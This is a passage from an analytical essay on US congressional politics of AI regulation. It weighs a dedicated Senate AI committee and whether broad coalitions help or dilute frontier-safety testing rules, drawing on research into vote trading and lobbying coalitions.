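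Van Hollen wanted a different institution from Hickenlooper, a joint committee with members from both chambers that would work on bipartisan legislation. He also wanted stronger oversight by existing committees and the return of the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research office that lawmakers closed in 1995. A spokesperson for Schumer told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with incoming Democratic committee chairs on an AI agenda for January and would seek comprehensive legislation, but did not mention a new committee. The Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) that Democrats were still debating how best to move quickly.

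Democratic senators chose Schumer over Van Hollen as their leader on 1 December by 38 votes to 12, according to Senate sources cited in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026). The result doesn't measure support for Van Hollen's AI plan, because the ballot was private and both men had promised to make AI a priority. Peter Welch of Vermont, who voted for Van Hollen, spoke of change and named affordability and opposition to the Trump administration as the issues ahead. Ed Markey of Massachusetts wanted the caucus to have a choice. Neither mentioned AI in the statements Lee quoted. A leadership contest, like a general election, combines dozens of issues in one vote, so even when a candidate campaigns on AI, the result doesn't clearly show what voters think of his position on it.

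The result settles who sets the Senate's schedule. For now, it also favours working through existing committees, because Schumer has put his effort there.

### Would a dedicated committee help?

The best argument for a committee dedicated to AI is that it would keep working on AI after other legislators had turned to other issues. The Commerce Committee is responsible for all interstate commerce as well as science and technology, so its chair can spend a month on AI but then has to turn to airlines or telecommunications. Hickenlooper hopes a dedicated committee would shine a "constant spotlight" on AI, which the forums could not do because they lasted only one autumn.

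A committee also builds expertise, which Congress otherwise holds mostly in individual people. Two of the three Senate committees that have advanced safety proposals are about to lose their senior Democrats, because Gary Peters of Homeland Security and Richard Durbin of Judiciary did not run for re-election in 2026. Some of their staff will leave too. Aides who worked only on AI for two years could learn to tell a serious evaluation from a superficial one, and a committee with subpoena power could demand test results that companies prefer to keep private.

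The most serious objection is that many select committees can investigate and recommend but can't send a bill to the floor. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* describes a panel with subpoena power that would produce legislative recommendations. Those recommendations would go to the chairs of Commerce, Judiciary and the other committees, who might not welcome advice from a body that had taken over their hearings. The proposal could add a stage to the process without removing any.

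In 2007 the U.S. House created a select committee on energy independence and global warming, over the objections of John Dingell, whose Energy and Commerce Committee had long controlled the subject. Ed Markey, then a House member, chaired the new committee, which had no authority to write legislation. The large climate bill that the House passed in 2009 came through Energy and Commerce, where Markey also had a seat. The Senate never voted on the bill, and the House's new Republican majority let the select committee lapse in 2011.

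The panel may have helped by keeping attention on the subject and preparing some of the arguments, and it evidently didn't stop the House from passing the bill. However, Markey's seat on the standing committee probably helped the bill more than his chairmanship of the select one. Supporters of an AI panel might conclude that some of its members should also sit on Commerce and Judiciary.

A select committee can have the power to write legislation. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence does, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with advancing the bill that set up an AI security centre inside the National Security Agency. The Senate created that committee in 1976 after a temporary investigation exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. Its authority depends on the resolution that established it, as an AI committee's would. But the more authority the resolution gave an AI committee,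 the more the existing chairs would lose, and the harder they would probably fight it. A joint committee would also need the House's agreement.

A committee on AI would also have many issues to consider besides frontier safety. Gallego wants his to examine national security, workers, children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections, infrastructure and energy, as well as safeguards. Most of these have larger and better-organised constituencies than model testing does. A testing rule would no longer compete with airline regulation for attention, but it would compete with data centres and chatbots for children, which are much easier to explain to the public. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, makes a narrower case, based on the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. A remit that narrow would protect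 a technical goal better, but fewer senators would have a reason to vote for it.

American states offer some evidence of what AI committees do in practice, though most of theirs are study groups or task forces that don't handle bills. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched all 50 states for AI committees set up by legislatures or executives. They found them in 31 states, 18 of which had published at least one report. The reports called for responsible use of AI but consistently emphasized its benefits more than its risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and in general terms. Evidently, a dedicated body can study AI for a year without producing anything a drafter could use in a testing law.

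Migineishvili and colleagues cite a more hopeful finding from earlier work by Parinandi and others: states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. Committees may help such laws pass, but it is equally possible that legislatures already inclined to regulate AI set up the committees. Consumer protection also interests a much wider public than frontier safety does, so the finding may not extend to a rule that binds a handful of companies.

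Congress could get some of the expertise without the fight over jurisdiction by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which would serve every committee. Informal groups can also share knowledge between committees. The Senate AI Caucus, which has no jurisdiction, says 15 of its bills have become law since 2019, including one that helped launch a national AI research initiative. But funding research is easier than imposing duties on companies, so this record doesn't show that the caucus could get a testing rule passed. A committee chair could also ignore good advice from a research office or a caucus, so neither would solve the problem of attention.

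A new committee would probably contribute more to the AI laws of 2028 than to those of early 2027. It would need a resolution, members, a budget and staff before its first hearing, and then months to learn the subject. The Senate Commerce Committee already has all of these. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is in line to become chair in January. She would decide whether to put a testing bill drafted around the Commerce Department on the committee's agenda before Schumer made any decision about it.

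## The argument that broad coalitions dilute narrow goals

A committee chair like Cantwell has to satisfy allies as well as set the committee's calendar. Child-safety groups, trade unions and opponents of data centres all want AI laws from the new majority, and they probably have more voter support than frontier safety does. Some supporters of frontier safety rules see these groups as natural partners. Others think a narrow goal tends to lose out inside a broad coalition, even when nobody in the coalition objects to it.

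The researcher and writer Anton Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, turned this worry into an argument about AI. He published the essay around 9 October 2025. It responds to a proposal that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had made "last week", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Be It Enacted* (2025) carries that proposal under the date of 2 October. A week after the essay, Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, returned to the subject, and the archive of his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, dates the second piece to 16 October. He was therefore writing more than a year before the midterm elections. He wanted safety advocates to accept preemption of some state AI laws in exchange for a federal frontier safety law, and part of his case was that their existing allies would not get them much. That part has five premises:

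1. Rising public concern about AI attaches to jobs and children, not to frontier safety.
2. Allies with those concerns have no reason to prefer a frontier safety rule to a rule aimed at their own concern.
3. Rules aimed at other harms do little to reduce frontier risk.
4. When a deal needs a concession, negotiators cut a clause that has no leverage of its own.
5. Opponents aim at the clause that voters notice least.

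If premises 1 to 3 hold, the laws that a broad coalition passes for its own reasons won't help much with frontier safety. Premises 4 and 5 concern the obvious remedy of adding a frontier clause to one of those laws. Leicht concedes that safety groups have money and expertise to offer, but he expects these to count for less as groups with more voters take an interest in AI, leaving safety advocates as marginal members of a powerful alliance.

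Even if all five premises are true, a broad coalition could still be the best option, because a safety group working alone might get even less.

### Three outcomes that people call dilution

A goal is diluted when it loses priority, precision or force because its backers also pursue other goals. Critics of broad coalitions use "dilution", or a similar term, for three different outcomes.

One way a broad coalition can dilute a narrow goal is by giving it lower priority. A coalition with a crowded agenda might leave the text of a testing bill unchanged but never work to pass it.

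Dilution can also mean that a bill moves forward but requires less of companies. California's AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots, is an example. The original version would have required makers of AI models to put their products through a safety audit, according to Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*. The legislature passed a milder version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025.

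The third outcome is a longer bill that leaves the rule unchanged. A law that requires independent evaluation and also funds AI literacy classes requires just as much evaluation as one without the classes, so by the definition above it isn't diluted. The extra sections can still lead to dilution if they attract new opponents, or if the enforcing agency has to spread the same staff across more duties. Leicht objects to additions for the first reason, because he thinks the usual language on current harms would make the industry much less willing to make a deal.

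Supporters of a testing rule need to know whether a coalition is likely to neglect the rule or weaken it. A promise of an early hearing helps against neglect, but it doesn't stop negotiators from weakening the text afterwards.

### What the public and the allies want

Frontier safety starts well behind other AI issues in public concern. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic. Organisers seem to have concluded that they should campaign on other AI issues. *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026) reports that when a new group called the Alliance for a Better Future began pressing Washington for AI safeguards in March 2026, it warned about risks to children and workers.

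Popular and unpopular concerns are less distinct than premise 1 suggests, though. According to Transformer, cyberattacks rank fairly high among the public's worries about AI, and Leicht's April 2026 essay *Seductive Salience* lists misuse of AI for cyberattacks among the most pressing risks. So the public already worries about at least one part of frontier safety, even if few voters connect a fear of hacking with a bill on model evaluation. A 2025 poll is also of little use for predicting later concern, and concern about extinction rose in September 2026.

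Premise 2 is easier to believe. Leicht argues that a group worried mainly about jobs has no good reason to back a frontier rule if it could have a rule about jobs instead. According to *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026), White House officials were reportedly sounding out support in June 2026 for a package of children's online safety and digital likeness rules in exchange for preemption. If officials could win enough votes with those rules, they would not need to offer anything on frontier risk. But the reported offer only shows what officials thought would win support.

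A trade union can also support more than one bill, although the premise depends on a choice between them. It can endorse both a rule on layoffs and a rule on testing, and the second endorsement adds almost no burden. But it might not spend staff time on the testing rule or call in favours for it.

Research on American advocacy groups suggests that broad coalitions often dilute narrow goals. In *Do Interest Groups Represent the Disadvantaged?* (2006), the political scientist Dara Strolovitch surveyed almost 300 organisations that speak for women, racial minorities and low-income people, and interviewed officers at forty, to learn how well they represent the worst-off among these groups. The organisations were considerably less active on issues that affected disadvantaged subgroups than on those that affected better-off members. Women's organisations, for example, did more on affirmative action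 in higher education than on welfare reform, which mattered to women with low incomes.

The number of people affected didn't explain the difference in attention. Organisations gave plenty of attention to issues important to advantaged subgroups, even when those issues affected few members, and presented them as if they concerned nearly everyone. They described the issues of disadvantaged subgroups as narrow. Supporters of frontier safety may recognise the pattern, since a testing rule binds a handful of companies but is meant to protect many people.

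The Scholars Strategy Network's *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?*, Strolovitch's own summary of the research, reports that feminist and civil rights groups put less energy into coalitions to help minority women than into coalitions that served their more advantaged members. Minority women belong to the constituencies of both kinds of group, so a joint campaign seems the ideal way to help them. The groups' officers weren't hostile, and many knew they ought to do better.

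Strolovitch's findings are decent evidence that an ally can sincerely support a goal and do little about it, which is the kind of dilution where a goal gets lower priority. They don't show that the neglected subgroups would have done better alone, because Strolovitch compared issues within organisations rather than comparing subgroups that joined with subgroups that stayed independent. The parallel is also imperfect because low-income women had little money to put behind their demands, while AI safety groups are well funded and can pay for their own lawyers and lobbyists.

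Some of the organisations had found partial remedies. They used special decision rules to move neglected issues to the top of the agenda, and they made sure that people from the neglected subgroups served on their boards and staff. An AI coalition could try something similar, for instance by agreeing at the start that no member will endorse a package that has lost its testing clause. Members would find this promise hardest to keep in the last days of a negotiation, when it would matter most.

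### Whether other people's rules reduce frontier risk

Leicht thinks popular concern about subjects such as jobs and child safety is likely to produce plenty of "mediocre and easily-dodged policy". He doesn't think such policy can do much about a problem as complex as frontier safety. An age check on a chatbot, for example, doesn't test whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

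Mandatory testing is the best counterexample, because many child-safety groups want it too. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, which lobbied for the stronger version of AB 1064, told Transformer that AI models should have to go through testing, as new children's car seats do. 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* describes an international coalition with a similar demand. Another coalition wants regular third-party audits, according to The Daily Signal's *Coalition Calls for Lawmakers, Tech Industry to Make AI Safer for Kids*.

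People who agree on "testing" may have different tests in mind. The coalition that The Daily Signal describes wants child development experts to take part in testing. These experts could learn much about how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager by using the finished product. Testing whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon requires biologists, and probably access to the model before release and without its usual safeguards. A child-safety audit would therefore miss most of what the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would look for. It could still create a body of trained auditors and a legal right of access to company records, both of which a later frontier rule could use.

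Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that ideally federal law would require transparency and auditing of frontier companies' safety practices in general, and address risks to children within that framework. He worries that a separate law for each harm would produce a patchwork.

Leicht saw more promise in child safety in a slightly earlier essay, *AI & Child Safety*. He argued that age limits mostly fail because children get round them, and that lawmakers should use the attention on child safety to write broader rules on how advanced systems treat impressionable users. He favoured private regulators that the government would license and constrain. This resembles the FRONTIER Act's system of licensed verifiers, although he was thinking more of near-term harms than long-term risks.

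The two essays are consistent, since he was recommending a policy in one and predicting what politicians would do in the other. But if child safety offered the opening he described, premise 3 is true only of the laws that legislators tend to write. Someone with a better draft ready at the right moment could get a law passed that does help.

### How a clause gets lost

A safety group might ask the sponsors of a child-safety law to include more powers for CAISI, the federal government's centre for AI testing. Leicht doubts that such a clause would last, because an industry group or a wavering legislator could ask for a concession shortly before the final vote, and the clause would be the easiest thing to give up. The other members of the coalition would have to risk their own law to save it, and he sees little reason to expect that of them.

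Modest risks in each round of bargaining can add up to a large one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clause has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each of five rounds: one in committee and one on the floor in each chamber, then a last one between the chambers. If the rounds are independent, its chance of surviving all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent a round, it would be about 59 per cent, and at 95 per cent, about 77 per cent.

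This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rounds are independent. Suppose instead that four clauses in five have a determined defender and are never cut, while the fifth has none and is cut in the first round. A clause's chance of surviving all five rounds is then 80 per cent, the same as its chance of surviving the first. Real bargaining is presumably somewhere in between, since a clause that has lasted three rounds probably has someone protecting it. One legislator who is present at every stage and won't give way may therefore do more to protect a technical clause than a few extra points of public support.

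The calculation also leaves out the clause's chance of passing as a separate bill. If the larger bill has a 30 per cent chance of becoming law and the clause has a 33 per cent chance of surviving in it, the clause has about a 10 per cent chance overall. That is low, but still twice the chance of a separate bill with a 5 per cent chance of passing.

*One Obstacle among Many* (Curry and Lee 2022) examines how much majority parties in Congress achieved on 284 of their top priorities from 1985 to 2020. It identifies the priorities from leaders' opening speeches and the bill numbers reserved for leaders, and uses news coverage to judge how much of each one the party achieved.

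| What the majority party got | Unified government (69 priorities) | Divided government (215 priorities) |
|---|---|---|
| Most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
| Some of what it wanted | 22% | 34% |
| Nothing | 43% | 51% |

The United States will have divided government from January 2027, so the right-hand column applies to the new Democratic majority. Leaders listed about 16 priorities in a typical Congress. Becoming one of them would be a success for a testing bill, but about half of the priorities listed under divided government produced no law.

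When one party controlled both chambers and the presidency, the filibuster accounted for about a third of the failures, and Curry and Lee attribute the rest to disagreement within the majority party. Under divided government, the opposing party caused 57 per cent of failures through vetoes, filibusters and control of the other chamber, but internal disagreement still accounted for a large share. Large majorities can also be divided. In 2009, Democrats held 256 House seats but needed Republican votes to pass their climate bill because too many of their own members opposed it.

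These findings support a slightly different worry from Leicht's, that a coalition will disagree about a goal rather than neglect it. Health care reform was the Democrats' highest priority in 1993 and 1994, but they failed to pass it because they couldn't agree on questions such as whether employers should have to pay. A testing rule may divide a party less than that, if only because fewer members have made up their minds about it. However, in many of the failures that Curry and Lee attribute to disagreement, Congress took no formal action. Curry and Lee read these as failures to agree on a text, but some may have been closer to neglect, and the two are hard to tell apart when nothing happens.

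The study also gives a good example of a lost clause. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the presidency in 2017 and 2018, and they wanted a farm bill with new work requirements for people who receive food assistance. The clause was prominent and had the majority party's support, but they passed the farm bill in 2018 without it. The audit in AB 1064 also had committed backers in child-safety advocates, who wanted it for their own reasons. Leverage evidently helps less than premise 4 implies when other people object strongly enough to a clause's effects.

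Premise 5 concerns opposition from industry. Leicht reasons that if voters care about the main subject of a large AI bill, an industry campaign fund may be unable to stop the bill but could still get a frontier AI clause removed, since few people would miss it. He thinks child-safety and labour groups might then decide that AI safety advocates attract hostile lobbyists, and stop inviting them to meetings.

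Attacks sometimes backfire by making an obscure bill famous. One fund chose the sponsor of New York's frontier safety bill as its first target. Leicht wrote in *The Night Before Preemption* that this had quite plausibly guaranteed the bill would become law.

Low public attention can also help a narrow goal. Leicht explains in *The Devil You Know* that Donald Trump's coalition let its supporters from the technology industry have their way on cryptocurrency because almost nobody else in the coalition cared. A request that no other member minds is easy to grant, but the same indifference makes a clause easy to remove once a determined opponent appears. Frontier safety has had determined, wealthy opponents, and that probably explains more of its difficulty than voters' indifference does. If the largest developers came to accept a testing rule, a coalition might pass it as easily as Trump's coalition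 granted the requests on cryptocurrency.

### The case for a wide alliance

Supporters of a broad coalition accept some of Leicht's facts but draw the opposite conclusion. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI whatever happens, and that the organised groups that take part will shape what it passes. If safety advocates stay out of ordinary politics, he argues, the law will leave out their concerns. He also doubts that they could ever match the industry's money and influence alone, so he thinks they need allies whose members vote, work for AI companies or buy from them.

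Transformer's article then uses the polling to answer Leicht's fear that other causes will push frontier safety out of legislation. Existential risk is already last on the public's list, so it has little priority to lose. A small part of a strong coalition's effort could easily be worth more than the whole effort of a weak one. John Sherman of the AI Risk Network, whose own main concern is extinction, says more bluntly that advocates who refuse to work through other issues are "not getting anywhere" and should run towards people who worry about their children or about data centres.

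Some supporters of an alliance also deny that the goals are as separate as Leicht presents them. McCoy describes lost jobs, surveillance and harm to children as symptoms, and unaccountable investors and executives as the disease. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that the same people and companies are behind different AI harms. If that is right, a law that gives officials access to the companies' records, or makes the companies liable for damage, would serve every member of the coalition. Premise 3 would then be false for an important class of laws.

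Lam Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, adds that staying apart left those who wanted hardly any rules free to dominate, while people worried about catastrophe argued with people worried about bias, fraud and corporate power. Tran wants an "unlikely coalition", the historian Thomas Sugrue's term for an alliance based on shared stakes in a crisis rather than shared ideology. The example is the United Packinghouse Workers of America, in which Black and white workers fought together in the 1940s for better pay and conditions.

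The packinghouse workers are a weaker precedent than they seem, because they wanted the same things from the same employers. A parent who wants age checks and a researcher who wants tests for biological risks have the same opponent but make different demands. McCoy's point about power is much harder to answer. A group with no votes and less money than its opponents has to rely on someone else's power, and even the bargain that Leicht prefers would depend on the industry's goodwill.

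McCoy's argument does not settle what the law should contain. Leicht holds that public attention adds political force but reduces precision, and that in frontier safety a roughly right law may be worthless or harmful. His example is an AI bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he considers so badly designed that even its supporters defended it only as a way to send a message. He admits that people who think catastrophe is very likely might reasonably take that risk anyway.

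Popular issues may also not bring in activists. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports tests in several countries of competing political messages about the economic effects of AI. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less willing to take part in political action. A campaign about jobs might therefore persuade people without getting them to protest. The result may not apply to child safety, where the harm is more concrete.

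Leicht expected the chances for frontier policy to shrink after the midterms, but the Democrats' plans for mandatory testing suggest that this hasn't happened so far. There is less evidence on whether broad coalitions weaken a bill's text. The FRONTIER Act's auditing rules became sharper in redrafting, but its sponsors had also dropped other subjects from the bill, which is roughly what Leicht would have advised. The hard bargaining over Senate votes and the president's signature hasn't begun.

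## The argument that broad coalitions deliver narrow goals

Many narrow measures survive hard bargaining. For example, the United States restricts sugar imports, which helps a few thousand farms and makes sugar slightly more expensive for everyone else. Most voters couldn't describe the rule. It lasts because growers care about it a great deal and politicians lose almost no support by keeping it. Supporters of frontier safety rules might hope that a large party would treat their rules similarly.

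### Parties as alliances of narrow groups

*A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) describes parties as "coalitions of narrow interests in pursuit of policy demands". It starts with these groups, whereas one common view of parties starts with politicians, who want to hold office and choose whatever policies will win votes. A farm lobby, a trade union and a religious movement might each want a few things intensely and have no strong views on what the others want. None of them can elect a government alone, so they agree on candidates who will deliver what each group wants.

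The groups have most influence when the party picks its candidates. A legislator who owes a seat to all three groups will tend to vote for all three programmes without new pressure each time. Voters could object, but the party needs to please them only enough to win, and they usually know too little about policy to demand much. Bawn and colleagues call the area that voters don't monitor the "electoral blind spot".

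As Leicht recognised, low public attention can help a narrow request succeed or cause it to fail. If Bawn and colleagues are right, the outcome depends on whether the group making the request belongs to the party's alliance. A group that helped choose the candidates can expect something in return, unlike one that first approaches the party with a policy paper after the election.

Any organised group that wants something voters don't watch can use the blind spot, including AI developers and groups that want no rule at all. The theory also fits some countries better than others. Scholars have applied it almost entirely to American parties, which choose candidates in primaries that outside groups can influence. British parties keep closer control over who stands for them.

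### A worked example of vote trading

Suppose a legislature contains three groups of equal size. Union allies want a rule on layoffs, parents' allies want age checks for chatbots, and safety advocates want independent testing. Each group gains 5 from its own measure and loses 1 from each of the others, perhaps because they cost money or annoy a donor. If the groups vote on each measure separately and honestly, every measure fails by 2 to 1. If they agree to pass all three, each group gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3.

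With n groups, each one's net gain from passing everything is 5 − (n − 1).

| Number of groups | Gain from own measure | Loss from the others' measures | Net result for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | −1 |

With seven groups, everyone would be better off if nothing passed. But a group that gave up only its own measure would fall from −1 to −6, because it would lose the benefit of 5 and still bear the burden of the other six measures. A coalition can therefore deliver every narrow goal its members have and still make all of them worse off, even though a group that judges the deal only by whether its testing rule became law would call it a success.

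The example also shows why marginal members fear that their partners might drop their clause. Two of the three groups are enough for a majority. If the union and parents' allies pass only their own two measures, each of them gets 4 instead of 3, and the safety advocates end up at −2.

The incentive to exclude a group depends on how much the others lose from its measure, and they may lose very little from a narrow one. A testing rule that binds a handful of companies takes almost nothing from parents or unions. If every other group lost 0.1 from each measure instead of 1, the net gain from passing all the measures would stay positive with up to fifty groups. The unions and parents would each gain only 0.1 by dropping the safety advocates, which is hardly enough to justify a dispute. A narrow goal can therefore be easy for a coalition to support, unless the coalition includes people who would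 lose a lot from the rule, such as a senator whose state expects a large investment from an AI developer.

### The paradox of vote trading

Political scientists used to disagree about whether vote trading is good for the people who do it. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, argued that each trade helps the traders but can harm everyone outside it. If enough people trade, the total harm can exceed the gains.

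In *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, Casella and Macé (2020) work through an example from Riker and Brams with three voters and six proposals. Each voter gains a total of 10 from four of the proposals if they pass, and loses 4 from each of the other two. Every proposal has two supporters, so without vote trading all six pass and each voter has a net gain of 2.

Voters 2 and 3 then make a deal in which each helps defeat a proposal the other hates. Each gives up something worth 2 to avoid a loss of 4. Voter 1 liked both defeated proposals, so voter 1's total falls to −4, but voter 1 can make similar deals with each of the others.

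| Stage | Proposals that would pass | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After voters 2 and 3 trade | 4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After voters 1 and 2 trade | 2 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After voters 1 and 3 trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade helped both voters who made it, yet all three voters ended up worse off than when they started. These voters traded to defeat proposals, while the seven groups traded to pass them, but in both cases the harm arises because part of the loss from a trade between two parties falls on a third.

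Riker and Brams still thought that occasional vote trading by legislators was probably good for society. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Uslaner and Davis (1975) extended the analysis to decisions that require unanimity and found that the problem remains.

Casella and Macé reviewed the theory that followed, along with laboratory experiments, and found that trading votes makes groups better off than ordinary majority voting only under strong assumptions. They saw more promise in letting voters save up votes for the decisions that matter most to them, which requires no trading partner. Congress doesn't work that way. Their review also left out research on real legislatures, so we can't judge from it how much good or harm actual trades have done.

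One result from this literature is that a trade is worth making only if each side holds a vote that would change an outcome. A House member whose party already has enough votes for its priorities therefore has little to offer. A Republican senator willing to help Democrats end a filibuster has considerable leverage, and could ask in return for changes to a testing bill or for something unrelated.

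### Why promises to vote later are hard to enforce

Riker and Brams assumed that traders hand over their votes like physical ballots, so nobody can cheat. Legislators exchange promises instead, and the measures may come up for a vote months apart.

Suppose the three groups in the first example vote on layoffs in March, age checks in June and testing in September. By September the union and parents' allies already have what they wanted, and testing would leave each of them 1 worse off, so they vote against it. The safety advocates expect this, so they have no reason to support age checks in June. The parents' allies expect that in turn, so they refuse to help with layoffs in March. Nothing passes, and each group gets 0 instead of 3.

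The deal unravels completely only if the groups never expect to need one another again. A senator who breaks a promise to party colleagues in September will find it harder to get their help the following spring, and party leaders can withhold favours from members who break their word. This is one advantage of a party over an alliance formed for a single vote. It is also a problem for a single-purpose group, because partners may doubt that a group that plans to stop once it has passed one law will be around to return the favour.

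Legislators can avoid the timing problem by putting all the measures in one bill. If they use separate bills, it helps safety advocates to have theirs passed first. Advocates who agree to wait until other Democratic priorities have passed may wait a long time, and they are relying on their partners' goodwill.

### Evidence from alliances of lobbying groups

Vote trades seldom leave a written record, so researchers have found them hard to study directly. Alliances of lobbying groups are easier to study, because organisations take public positions and sign joint letters.

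Lorenz (2017, *Prioritized Interests*) studied 4,757 bills that members of Congress introduced between 2005 and 2014. Maplight, a nonprofit that tracks money and influence in politics, had recorded which organisations publicly supported or opposed each bill. Lorenz classified these organisations using a list of 430 industries and causes, and counted how many industries and causes were represented on each side. Three drug companies would count as one interest, while a doctors' association, an insurer and a patients' group would count as three. He looked at whether a committee marked up the bill (held a session to amend it) or sent it to the full chamber.

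Committees favoured bills whose supporters were more diverse than their opponents. A bill one standard deviation above the average on this measure had a 9.3-point higher probability of committee consideration than a bill one standard deviation below it. For the number of supporting organisations minus opponents, the same comparison gave a probability 10.8 points lower, although a later version of the study found little association with size in either direction. Campaign contributions made almost no difference. (Lorenz writes these changes as plain percentages, but they fit his coefficients only as percentage points.)

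The diversity effect is modest, given that a two-standard-deviation increase means adding about 18 industries or causes. Suppose a bill has a 20 per cent chance of committee consideration and already has more supporters than opponents. By Lorenz's estimates, support from five more organisations in five new industries would raise that chance to about 22 per cent, while support from five more in industries that already back the bill would lower it to about 19 per cent.

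Lorenz's explanation is that committee chairs have limited time and want to spend it on bills that can get through the later stages. Diverse support suggests that a bill can, since an insurers' association and a patients' group, for example, have ties to different legislators and can appeal to different constituents. If he is right, diversity should matter more when bills are harder to pass, and this is roughly what he found. The association was clear under divided government, especially for bills from the majority party, but he couldn't detect it when one party controlled Congress and the presidency.

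A testing bill from a Democratic sponsor would meet both conditions from January 2027. But Lorenz had far fewer bills from periods of unified government, so his failure to find an effect there is weak evidence that none exists. Democrats held both chambers under a Republican president in only one of the three divided Congresses he studied, the one elected in 2006.

The study can't show that diversity causes committees to act. A sensible bill may attract both a wide range of supporters and a chair's attention. Maplight also chose bills that were in the news or moving forward, and committees reported about 21 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent of all bills. A bill that receives a committee markup is also still far from becoming law.

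In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz illustrates the idea with two Republican bills from 2017. More organisations opposed that year's tax bill than supported it, but its supporters represented a wider range of interests, and it passed. The opponents of the bill to replace the Affordable Care Act represented a wider range of interests than its supporters, and it failed. These cases show that counting organisations can mislead, but two cases prove little, especially since a few senators' votes decided both bills.

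### Why unlikely allies might persuade

Robin Phinney, a political scientist whose 2017 book Lorenz draws on, studied alliances in the 1990s fight over US welfare reform. She gives three reasons why unlike partners might have more influence. They bring different skills and contacts. Their agreement suggests that a proposal has merits beyond one group's interests. And such alliances are hard to hold together, so the effort shows that the members care.

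For example, some Republicans wanted a "family cap" that would deny extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Anti-abortion groups opposed the cap because they feared it would lead to more abortions. Feminist groups, which disagreed with them about almost everything else, also opposed it because they thought it punished poor women. The Senate voted in 1995 to remove the national requirement, and the final law left the decision to the states.

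Phinney's work is better evidence about when diverse alliances form than about whether they win. She found these alliances on issues that were prominent, closely contested and uncertain in their effects. Those conditions could change a bill's chances, which is why Lorenz controlled for some of them. Welfare reform was also a single, very visible episode, and an AI testing rule may never get as much attention.

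### Diverse alliances before federal agencies

A testing law would probably leave many details to the Commerce Department, so a group that wins in Congress may also have to persuade the officials who write the rules. US agencies usually publish a draft rule, invite public comments, and explain in the final version how they responded.

Maraam Dwidar studied joint comments from interest groups on nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. As she explains in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), groups often suggest exact wording and agencies sometimes copy it, so she measured influence by how much language a comment shared with the final rule, after removing headings, footnotes and common words.

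*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) found that alliances had more influence when they combined different types of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group. Dwidar told the Niskanen Center that the effect sizes were "really striking". Alliances that combined Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups had no such advantage, and neither did those with business members or more resources.

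Shared wording is an imperfect measure of influence. A comment may resemble the final rule because the groups guessed what officials already planned to do, and one copied word can matter more than a page of copied background. Dwidar also started from a sample of interest groups, so the rules in the study aren't a random selection of agency rules.

Still, the finding about partisanship should interest anyone who hopes to impress officials with a left-right alliance on AI. Agency staff may care more about whether auditors, insurers and developers can all work with a proposed standard than about how their members vote. A bipartisan alliance could be useful in other ways. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to one if they take its bipartisanship as a sign that it will succeed.

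Dwidar has also studied groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. Strolovitch had found that such organisations neglect their most disadvantaged members. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) found that they were significantly more likely to advocate for these members when they lobbied in coalitions. But joining a coalition wasn't enough to influence the final rule. Influence depended on the coalition's characteristics, including how diverse its organisations were.

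### When diversity gets in the way

The evidence from Europe is less encouraging for narrow goals. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) examined 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions were significantly more likely to get what they wanted on salient issues, but were less successful than uniform ones on issues with low salience.

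Partners in a diverse coalition have to spend time agreeing on a position, and they risk annoying their own supporters. Junk argues that such a coalition is still worthwhile when many groups are fighting over an issue, because policymakers then worry more about a backlash and the partners have more reason to cooperate. When few groups are involved, showing broad support helps less, and a small set of like-minded experts may do better.

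Junk measured salience among lobbyists, not voters, so a testing rule could count as salient even if few voters follow it. Frontier AI rules already attract large developers, campaign funds, child-safety groups and think tanks, so the fight over whether to require independent evaluation is probably salient in Junk's sense. A later dispute about how verifiers should sample a model's answers might not be. Diversity could hurt a coalition there, and safety groups could reasonably send only specialists.

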